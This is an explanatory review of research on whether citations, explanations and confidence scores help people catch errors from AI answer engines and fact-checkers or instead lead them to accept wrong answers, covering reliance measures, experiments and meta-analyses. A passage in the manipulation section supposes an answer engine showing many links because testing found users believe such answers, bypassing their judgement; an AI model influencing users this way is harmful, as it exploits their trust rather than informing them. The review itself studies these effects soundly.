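# Do citations and explanations protect users from AI errors, or make the errors more convincing?

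## What would a citation or an explanation have to do to protect a user?

AI epistemic tools are AI systems that people use to find, check or weigh claims. They include answer engines (which reply to a question in prose instead of returning a list of links), automated fact-checkers and research assistants. Many run on large language models, which sometimes produce fluent but false statements. Users usually ask a question because they do not know the answer, so they have little basis for spotting such errors.

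Developers show supporting material with an AI's answer in the hope that users who see where the answer came from, or why the tool gave it, can notice when it is wrong. A citation points to an outside source that the user can open. An explanation gives supporting detail for the answer, and a reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before or alongside the answer. An uncertainty display uses words, colours or scores to show how likely all or part of an answer is to be wrong. Some tools add a verification prompt, a message telling the user to check the answer. Others use cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they can see or accept the AI's answer.

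This hope is older than today's chatbots. In the late 2010s, research programmes in "explainable AI" (XAI) worked on ways to show people why a system had made a particular prediction. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe the intuition: someone who sees a faulty explanation will look harder at the prediction that comes with it. (Experiments have often found that explanations make people accept wrong recommendations more readily.)

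Citations came to language models a little later. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 model to search the web, copy extracts from the pages it opened, and write an answer with those extracts as references. They included references mainly to help the people who compared pairs of answers for training. It is much easier to judge whether quoted passages support a paragraph on an unfamiliar subject than to judge whether the paragraph is accurate. A few months later Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, presented DeepMind's GopherCite, which attached a word-for-word quotation to its answer so that readers would not have to search a whole web page. Human raters found its answers both plausible and supported by the quotation 80% of the time on a set of factual questions, and 67% of the time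 on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

Both teams saw the limits of this. One test question for WebGPT was whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed. The model relied on an unreliable source and replied that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues warned that citations made the model's answers look more authoritative, which might lead people to rely too much on those answers. Menick and colleagues noted that "not all claims supported by evidence are true."

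A citation can rescue a user from a wrong answer only if the user suspects that the answer may need checking, checks it, finds the error, and changes their decision as a result. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on plausible but inaccurate AI output, separates this process into scepticism, verification and reliance. The process can fail at any step, even when the right information is easy to reach. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that the review cites, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although correct information was available elsewhere on the airline's website.

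A protective feature also has to leave users willing to accept correct answers. A feature that led them to reject every answer would keep them from accepting errors, but they would lose the correct answers too.

### Trust, reliance and discernment

Trust is an attitude, the sense that a system or an answer is dependable. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaire ratings. Reliance is the behaviour of adopting the AI system's answer or acting on it. Since the answer can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or reject it, there are four possible outcomes.

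| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The label in the bottom right corner is a little odd, because a user who rejects an answer is not relying on it. "Appropriate reliance" means both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

Discernment measures that pattern as the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong answers. Someone who accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a discernment of 40 percentage points. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey of such measures, uses a similar idea, that people rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. On this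 view, a person who accepts every suggestion from a very accurate system may perform well but is complying rather than relying appropriately.

Some experiments use a finer scheme, in which participants answer a question, see the AI's advice, then answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when a participant abandons a correct answer for wrong advice. A participant who switches from a wrong answer to correct advice shows "correct AI reliance". This design separates people whom the AI influenced from people who already agreed with it. The traditional scheme, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes it, uses only a single decision made with the AI's support. But the simpler table is closer to how people use an answer engine, since they seldom commit to an answer before asking.

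A study that measures only trust cannot show whether a feature protects users. Suppose two companies add citations to their answer engines, and average trust rises from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale at both. At one company, users open the links, accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones. At the other, nobody opens the links, and users accept more of both the right and the wrong answers.

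*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) points out that attitudes predict behaviour only loosely, so researchers who depend on questionnaires could wrongly assume that people will, or will not, rely on a system. Even if trust matched reliance perfectly, an overall trust rating would not distinguish reliance on right answers from reliance on wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues even report an earlier experiment on cognitive forcing in which participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

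This affects how much weight to give older results. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a large review of the explainable-AI literature, found that measures of trust and reliance focused on subjective ratings, including participants' own reports of how much they had relied on the AI. Such measures are still used. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, measures "intended reliance", meaning how willing participants say they are to rely on the system in later tasks, and distinguishes this from behaviour.

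*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) repeats the researcher Tim Miller's four requirements for a better study. Experimenters should measure performance on the task, put something at risk, let participants choose whether to rely on the AI, and vary how trustworthy the AI is. The last requirement is easy to overlook, but without it participants might never see a wrong answer that they could reject.

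### When more overreliance still means more correct decisions

A feature can make users more accurate overall while making them worse at catching errors. The simplest case is a question with two options, such as whether a claim is true or false. The user decides correctly by accepting a right answer or by rejecting a wrong one, since rejecting it leaves only the right option.

Let *p* be the probability that the tool is right. Suppose a feature raises the acceptance rate for right answers by *a* and the acceptance rate for wrong answers by *b*. The user gains *a* on the share *p* of questions that the tool gets right, and loses *b* on the remaining share, 1 − *p*. The share of correct decisions therefore changes by:

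**p·a − (1 − p)·b**

Setting this to zero and solving for *p* gives the break-even accuracy, **b/(a + b)**. If *a* and *b* are both positive, the feature raises the share of correct decisions when the tool is more accurate than this and lowers it when the tool is less accurate.

Suppose a fact-checker is right on 80 claims out of 100. Adding explanations raises users' acceptance of right verdicts from 70% to 80% and of wrong verdicts from 40% to 60%, so *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.20.

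| Out of 100 claims | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | 56 | 64 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 72 |
| Discernment | 30 points | 20 points |

Users make four more correct decisions, which the developer could fairly report as an improvement. But they also accept 12 wrong verdicts instead of 8, and their discernment drops by a third. If the explanations had the same effects at other levels of accuracy, they would increase correct decisions only when the fact-checker was right more than about 67% of the time (0.20/0.30). At 60%, users would make two fewer correct decisions per 100 claims.

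In the example, users who accepted every verdict would be correct 80 times out of 100, which is better than 72. When a tool is more accurate than its users, almost anything that makes them more compliant will raise their score. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that in studies where explanations improved performance, the explanations may have helped people understand the system, or they may have acted as a signal to trust it blindly. This ambiguity grows as tools improve. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, a feature could raise the acceptance rate for wrong answers by almost nineteen times as much as the rate for right ones and still improve users' average accuracy.

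A study needs to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, because the overall acceptance rate doesn't show which ones users reject. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and users who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override the AI only when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only when it is right.

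The formula counts every mistake equally, whether it concerns a trivia question or a drug dose. Also, most questions people ask an answer engine have more than two possible answers, so a user who rejects a wrong answer may still not find the right one. If they find it only a fraction *q* of the time (and never after rejecting a right answer), the loss shrinks to (1 − p)·q·b. Counting correct decisions then understates the harm of overreliance, because it treats a user who believes something false the same as one who is unsure.

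### Justifying an answer and explaining its cause

An explanation can justify an answer by giving reasons to think it is true. It can also be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what caused the system to produce the answer. A faithful explanation may not justify the answer, and vice versa.

A quotation can be good evidence for a claim that the model would have made without it. GopherCite, for example, generates its claim first and then a quotation to go with it. Both steps use the search results, and training rewards the model when the quotation supports the claim. But Menick and colleagues say that their method does not try to guarantee that the quotation describes why the model made the claim.

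A justification may be enough to check a single answer, provided the user can test it against something other than the tool. Someone who wants to know the year of a treaty can check the quoted line in the treaty without knowing how the model produced its answer. Faithfulness matters more when the user is deciding how much to rely on the tool in future. For example, a fact-checking tool might label every claim from an unfamiliar website false, but accompany each verdict with a sensible paragraph about the evidence. Even if the paragraph is accurate and the verdict is right, a user who takes the paragraph for a faithful explanation won't know that the tool will also reject true claims from unfamiliar websites.

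### Error, persuasion and manipulation

A feature can increase overreliance without manipulating anyone. A working definition of manipulation is influence that exploits or bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it, though philosophers have not settled on a precise definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in March 2026) explains that writers typically contrast manipulation with rational persuasion on one side and coercion on the other. It sorts most accounts of manipulation into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure, and finds difficulties with each.

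An influential paper, *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), defines manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion appeals openly to someone's ability to make up their own mind. Coercion takes away their acceptable alternatives, but they know it is happening. Manipulation steers their decision without their awareness, typically by exploiting a weakness in how people decide. It does not require a falsehood. In one of the paper's examples, a person who worries about gaining weight plans an evening of drinking, and friends post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that the person will see them. The person stays sober without realising that the friends planned it. Susser and colleagues consider this manipulation, even though the person would endorse the outcome.

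An obvious objection is that some manipulation is not hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues answer that influence the target is aware of is either coercion, if it is irresistible, or persuasion by bad reasons. That reply may not convince everyone, but the dispute matters less for citations and explanations because they do not usually influence users by nagging.

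Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation has to be intentional, but it is unclear whether software intends anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests variations of an interface and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. It could end up with a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. One response is that manipulation requires no intention. Another, from the philosopher Michael Klenk, is to look for a lack of concern about whether the influence reveals genuine reasons to the person being influenced. The working definition above depends on how the influence operates, so it can apply whether or not anyone intended the result.

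Suppose someone asks an answer engine whether a supplement improves sleep. If the engine misreads a clinical trial, answers yes, and links to the trial, it has made an honest error, which the user might find by opening the link. If it openly recommends the supplement and sets out the trial's results and weaknesses, that is persuasion, which the user can weigh and reject. But the engine might display ten links because testing showed that people believe answers with ten links, whatever the links contain. This bypasses the judgement of users who accept the answer because of the number of links, even if the supplement does work.

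## Do explanations make people accept wrong AI recommendations?

They sometimes do. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with predictive models, which sort cases into categories or estimate a number, rather than with chatbots. Participants see a case, such as a product review or a loan application, along with the model's recommendation, and make the final decision. Researchers then compare people who saw an explanation with people who didn't. In several of these experiments, explanations made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. In others they made no measurable difference, and in a few they helped.

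### When people and the AI are equally accurate

By 2020, several studies had found that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in each of these studies, the AI alone was more accurate than people using its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so agreeing with it more often would probably have raised their scores.

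Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Some participants decided whether beer reviews or Amazon book reviews were positive or negative. Others answered multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus for getting more than 90% right. Nobody could reach that score by copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

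The studies involved 1,626 people, with about 100 in each condition. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, software highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. No automated method could produce reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so the researchers wrote short arguments themselves, including arguments for wrong answers. Some versions explained only the recommended answer, and others also explained the AI's second choice.

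Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time without help, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. But explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, and on two of the three tasks it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong.

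| Task | Questions | AI accuracy | Unaided accuracy in pilot tests | Effect of explaining the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 84% | 87% | People less accurate |
| Book reviews | 50 | 84% | 85% | People more accurate, by 5% |
| LSAT questions | 20 | 65% | 67% | People less accurate |

The reviews had only two labels, so the lower accuracy on beer reviews means people accepted more of the AI's wrong recommendations. The LSAT questions had four options, so the drop in accuracy there is weaker evidence of overreliance.

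Participants saw few wrong recommendations, eight in each set of reviews and seven among the LSAT questions, so a few unusual items could have influenced the results. However, an earlier pilot study on beer reviews, which used a simpler model, found the same pattern.

The book reviews may have turned out differently because most people could already correctly classify the ones the AI got wrong. Participants learned whether they were right after every answer, so they could notice that the AI made obvious mistakes. In a sample of participants' own descriptions, 30% of those who worked on book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. Bansal and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. If they are right, this is not very reassuring for users of answer engines, who seldom find out right away that an answer was wrong.

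They also tried an "adaptive" explanation, which gave reasons for the AI's second choice as well as its first whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Of the 25 low-confidence recommendations in each set of reviews, 18 were right. Someone who became more sceptical of all 25 would risk rejecting many of the 18 right ones to catch the seven wrong ones.

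### Seeing exactly how the model works

The highlights in these experiments were only estimates of which words had mattered to a complex model. Perhaps people would catch more errors if they could see exactly how a model worked. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people. The model estimated apartment prices in New York City by multiplying features, such as the number of bathrooms, by fixed amounts and adding up the results. Some participants saw these amounts, which fully explain how the model calculates a price. Others saw a "black box" that gave only the price. Both groups saw the same apartments and the same model prices.

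The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Participants who saw the $350,000 figure in the formula could have worked out why. Yet in the first experiment, people who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who did not.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of showing the formula on how far people corrected the price |
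|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

On ordinary apartments, people who saw a simple two-feature formula were better at guessing the model's price than people who saw an eight-feature black box, but they followed the model's predictions no more closely. The formula seems to have stopped people noticing that an apartment was odd, without persuading them that the model was good, which is a different problem from the one Bansal and colleagues found.

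Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself, but anchoring could also have explained the result. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's price before giving their own. People who had seen the formula guessed accurately, which may have anchored them to a price that was too high. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and people who saw the formula still made smaller corrections, so anchoring to their own guesses can't be the whole explanation.

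A warning in red text that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms led people to make larger corrections and mostly removed the difference between the groups. This fits the idea of distraction, although the experiment did not measure attention directly. The warning relied on the researchers knowing in advance which apartments were unusual. They suggest training a separate model to detect such cases.

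In the third experiment, where the formula did no harm, participants priced every apartment themselves before they learned that a model existed. They may have spotted the strange layouts while doing so. (Asking people to commit to an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing.)

Even when people couldn't see its formula, the model helped with some apartments and hurt with others. In the first two experiments, it improved people's estimates for ordinary apartments. But on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced, people who had its help did worse than people who had none, and those who saw the formula did worst.

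### Explanations compared with confidence scores

An explanation might indicate how confident the model is, though less directly than a confidence score. If no single feature counts strongly for or against a prediction, a user might realize the prediction was a close call and become more careful.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested the effects of showing people an AI's confidence and explanations. Participants used census details, such as age and occupation, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the AI's.

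In the experiment on confidence scores, which had 72 participants, people who saw the scores adopted the AI's predictions more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who saw no scores adopted them at about the same rate whatever the AI's confidence. The scores helped people tell strong recommendations from weak ones, but they did not make the final decisions more accurate. People tended to struggle with the same cases as the AI, so participants who overruled it when it was unsure usually had no better answer.

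In the experiment on explanations, participants saw a bar chart of how much each detail had pushed the prediction up or down. They adopted the AI's predictions at about the same rate at every level of confidence, much like people who saw neither the charts nor the confidence scores. But only nine people saw the charts, and Zhang and colleagues compared them with groups of nine from the earlier experiment. These groups were large enough to show a significant difference between the charts and the confidence scores, but too small to rule out a moderate effect of the charts, good or bad.

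Another kind of explanation gives the expected consequences of each choice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* describes a pilot study in which 121 people decided whether to approve 12 loan applications. The AI's recommendation was right for 8 of them. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw how important each feature was to the model, and a third saw the predicted financial outcomes of lending and of refusing.

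People who saw the predicted outcomes followed the AI more often than the other groups did, especially when it was wrong. The result is preliminary, since each person saw only four wrong recommendations, but it isn't surprising. The model recommends whichever option has the better predicted outcome, so the predicted outcomes always favour the recommendation, and users who treat them as further evidence are counting the same evidence twice.

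### Why an explanation might raise acceptance

People may take the presence of an explanation, more than its content, as a sign that the AI is generally capable. On this account, they then follow its recommendations without examining them closely.

If this is right, an empty explanation should work as well as a real one. Psychologists call empty explanations "placebic", after the placebo pill. The best-known example is a 1970s experiment at a photocopier by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. People let a stranger go ahead of them for an empty reason (needing to make copies) about as readily as for a real one, as long as the request was small.

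Some evidence suggests the same thing happens with AI. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* reports an earlier study in which people followed recommendations more often when they came with an explanation, even one with random content. Random content gives no reason to believe a recommendation, so something other than the content must have persuaded those participants.

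Other results fit this account less well. If explanations made an AI look more competent, people should report more confidence in it. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw the simple formula reported more confidence than people who saw the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they followed the model no more closely on ordinary apartments, and the second experiment found no significant difference in confidence. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) measured people's confidence in their own decisions. An AI's help raised this slightly, but the study found no evidence that explanations raised it further.

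Explanations may also let people read less and so miss the AI's errors. Bansal and colleagues put their highlights in the text of each review, so participants could read those parts and skim the rest. In their example, a review opened positively but ended negatively, and the AI wrongly labelled it positive. A participant who stopped reading after the highlighted opening would have agreed with the AI.

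When participants described how they had used the AI, 29 (9%) said they used the explanations to read faster, and 17 (5%) said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. The question was open-ended, so others may have done either without mentioning it. People who use an explanation as a summary rely on the AI to choose both the answer and what they read. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people are more likely to check an answer when the explanation makes checking easy.

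Sometimes people may accept a wrong recommendation because they read the explanation and find it convincing, as when a participant reads a plausible argument for a wrong LSAT answer. Making explanations clearer or more persuasive could then lead more people to accept wrong recommendations. Higher-quality explanations did not solve the problem either. In one condition of the beer-review task, a person, rather than the software, chose the highlights. Of the participants who saw these highlights, 70% rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score, but the group that saw the highlights was not significantly more accurate. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations should aim to inform users about when the AI's reasoning is sound, and that aiming to convince them may be a poor choice.

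These mechanisms can operate together, and most of the experiments were not designed to separate them. However, the mechanisms call for different remedies. A shorter explanation might help someone overwhelmed by numbers, but it would do little for someone who accepts an answer just because it has an explanation.

### What happens on average

Individual experiments disagree, so researchers have combined their results in meta-analyses. These usually report a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by how much scores typically vary from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

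*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments from nine articles. People who had an AI with explanations did better than people who had no AI, by 0.59, but this difference includes the benefit of the recommendation itself. Compared with people who had the same kind of AI without explanations, the gain was only 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30), which is consistent with a small harm, no effect or a modest benefit.

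Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as a type of explanation. They list the confidence-only condition in Bansal and colleagues' study as explained AI, and list no condition without explanations for that study. Bansal and colleagues' result, the best known on explanations and wrong recommendations, therefore does not seem to be included in the 0.07.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a larger and more recent synthesis of 27 articles, reached a similar conclusion. In its comparison of AI with and without explanations, which included 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance slightly on average. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. Performance did not differ significantly between feature-based explanations, similar examples, and counterfactuals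 (which describe what would have to change for the model to give a different result).

Both meta-analyses measure overall accuracy, which can hold steady or rise while overreliance increases, so they can't show whether explanations increase overreliance. The largest gain in Schemmer and colleagues' comparison came from van der Waa and colleagues' experiment on managing type 1 diabetes. Schemmer and colleagues also cite that experiment as evidence that explanations can convince people to follow incorrect suggestions.

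Two other meta-analyses measure how well people and AI systems perform together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed more than 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (an effect size of 0.23). Working together improved on that better result when the human was more accurate alone, but fell short of it when the AI was. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated successor that uses AI agents to find studies and extract their results, found a shortfall of 0.35 among experiments that also tested the AI alone. The two estimates' uncertainty ranges overlap, so this does not show that human-AI teams have become worse.

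These figures measure how well people and AI perform together, not the effect of explanations. But since teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate than the person, explanations could raise scores just by making people follow the AI more often.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with dozens of authors, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should stop trying to win users' trust with after-the-fact explanations of complex models. They would prefer qualified experts to test and certify what a system produces. The experiments give some support to their doubts that explanations improve decisions, but weaker support for abandoning explanations entirely, because the averages conceal a lot of variation. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the effect of adding explanations in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74.

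Part of that variation may come from the task. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) summarises earlier studies in which feature-based explanations helped people assess whether defendants would reoffend, but did not help them detect toxic comments. Even the same task can give opposite results. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, people who predicted reoffending with an AI and explanations in the form of decision rules did worse than people who had no help. This was the worst result in Schemmer and colleagues' comparison of explained AI with no AI.

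It is also unclear how far the results apply to experts. Bansal and colleagues, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Bansal and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to specialists such as doctors making a diagnosis. Specialists' knowledge might help them spot a bad explanation. But one of the studies that Lu and colleagues describe found that explanations led people who said they were more familiar with the task to rely too much on the AI.

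## When does an explanation help a person catch an error?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that experiments on explanations disagree so much because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the user check whether the answer is correct. Most of the explanations in those experiments instead describe how the AI reached its answer.

### Finding an answer and checking one

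Suppose an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the user has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws its path, the user can check whether the line crosses a wall, which takes much less effort than searching for a route. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a solution can take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed one by looking at each connection once.

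Highlighted words in a review save much less work. In Bansal and colleagues' example, a review that opens positively may end negatively, so the user still has to read all of it, which was the original task. Highlights can work well for other tasks. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights his birthplace in a trusted encyclopedia article, the highlight is enough to check the answer.

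An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels only 10% of images correctly, but whose explanations always let people tell whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept the AI's answer in the 10% of cases where it is right and label 80% of the rest correctly, for a total accuracy of 82%. If they could not check its answers, they would do better to ignore the AI.

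Fok and Weld also sorted 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, showing recommendations and confidence scores without explanations had the same effect. But Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were known, so their table is more an illustration of their argument than a test of it.

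### Why people might not check

Users may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. A user can accept the AI's answer, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. People pick the option that seems to offer the best balance between effort and the chance of a correct answer. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking easy enough to seem more worthwhile than simply accepting the answer.

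For example, suppose someone earns 50 cents for finding the right exit from a large maze, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Working alone, the person would succeed 90% of the time, but they would pay 20 cents to avoid the effort. Tracing the AI's path takes effort they would pay only 3 cents to avoid, and it exposes any mistake. If they find one, they solve the maze themselves.

- Accepting the answer is worth 0.8 × 50, or 40 cents.
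- Working alone is worth 0.9 × 50 − 20, or 25 cents.
- Checking is worth 40 cents from the AI's right answers, plus 5 cents (0.2 × 25) from solving the mazes it gets wrong, minus 3 cents for tracing the path. That makes 42 cents.

Checking wins narrowly, but small changes reverse the result.

| Situation | Accept | Work alone | Check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, path drawn on it | 40 | 25 | 42 | Check |
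| Same, but the path is in words and costs 12 cents to follow | 40 | 25 | 33 | Accept |
| Same as the first row, but the reward is 1 cent | 0.8 | −19.1 | −6.0 | Accept |
| Small maze that costs 2 cents to solve (always correctly) and 2 cents to check | 40 | 48 | 47.6 | Work alone |

More generally, let *p* be the probability that the AI is right, *c* the cost of checking, and *v* the value of doing the task oneself after subtracting the effort. Checking is worth more than accepting when:

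**c < (1 − p)·v**

In the first row, (1 − p)·v is 5 cents, which is more than the 3 cents that checking costs. If the AI were right 95% of the time, (1 − p)·v would be only 1.25 cents, and the person would do better to accept every answer. So people have less reason to check a more accurate tool, and the errors it still makes are more likely to go unnoticed. Higher stakes increase *v*, so they give people more reason to check.

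### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI recommended one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Whenever its answer was wrong, its explanation showed a path that went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could find the error.

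The first study compared people who saw only the recommendation with people who also saw the path highlighted on the maze. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares wide. Another study gave people the path as a list of directions, such as "left" and "up", beside the maze. A third varied the payment for each correct answer between 1 cent and 50 cents.

| Comparison | Maze | Reduction in overreliance (model units) | 95% credible interval |
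|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Small | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Large | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Large | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
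| 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Large | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The reductions are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. Under this model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies inside the interval, so an interval that excludes zero is good evidence of an effect.

Highlighted paths clearly reduced overreliance on the AI in large mazes, and the payment study replicated this with different participants. The evidence that highlighting helps more as mazes get harder is weaker, because the intervals for the three maze sizes overlap a lot.

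The written directions contained the same information as the highlights, but people who received them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who had no explanation. This fits the idea that effort matters, and it counts against the idea that any explanation makes people more compliant.

In a small exploratory study, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the AI's mistakes even more obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But each of them saw only three wrong answers, and a program that can detect when a path crosses a wall could reject the path without a person's help.

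Before trying mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues used questions about Wikipedia passages, for which the AI highlighted its answer in the text. They stopped two of these studies early because the effects did not appear to be large, and they did not report the figures. Many participants without highlights said they had skimmed or searched the passage, even when it was five paragraphs long, so the highlights probably saved little work.

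That interpretation is plausible, but researchers can easily fit the account to a disappointing result. If an explanation fails to help, they can say that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard to use. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest both reasons for Bansal and colleagues' results, the first for the reviews and the second for the LSAT questions. To make a firm prediction, researchers would need to measure the effort separately.

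The last maze study, with 76 people, came closer to doing this. Participants could solve mazes with only the AI's recommendation for 100 credits, worth at most ten cents, or with an explanation of the path as well for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the offer after each choice to find the point where participants valued the two options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. The explanations people valued more were the kinds that had tended to reduce overreliance in the earlier studies.

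### Explanations that show similar examples

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* reports more mixed results. In this study, 274 people used reference pictures to identify the species of birds in 12 photographs. They answered, saw an AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about seven of the photographs. One group saw no explanation, and a second saw highlights on the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI. A third group saw the two most similar photographs from the AI's training data, without species labels, and a fourth saw those photographs with highlights.

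| Explanation | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlights | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Similar photographs with highlights | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

People who saw similar photographs were more likely to adopt correct advice than people who saw only highlights. But they were also more likely to abandon a correct answer for wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Overall, no type of explanation improved reliance compared with having none.

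The photographs were probably easy to look at, so making an explanation easy to use is not enough. What the user can learn from it also matters. If a model confuses two species because they look alike, it may retrieve photographs that also look like the bird the user is trying to identify. The resemblance then seems to confirm the wrong answer, and without labels the user cannot tell which species the photographs show.

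In a second part of the study, participants guessed what the AI would suggest. When the AI was wrong and the explanations were of high quality, participants guessed its answer correctly about 34 percentage points more often with similar photographs than with highlights. People could therefore get better at predicting the AI without getting better at rejecting its mistakes. The researchers chose their analyses after collecting the data. They also tested only one method of producing each type of explanation, so other forms of examples may work differently. They cite an earlier image-classification study in which examples did help people identify incorrect advice.

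### When checking the explanation is not enough

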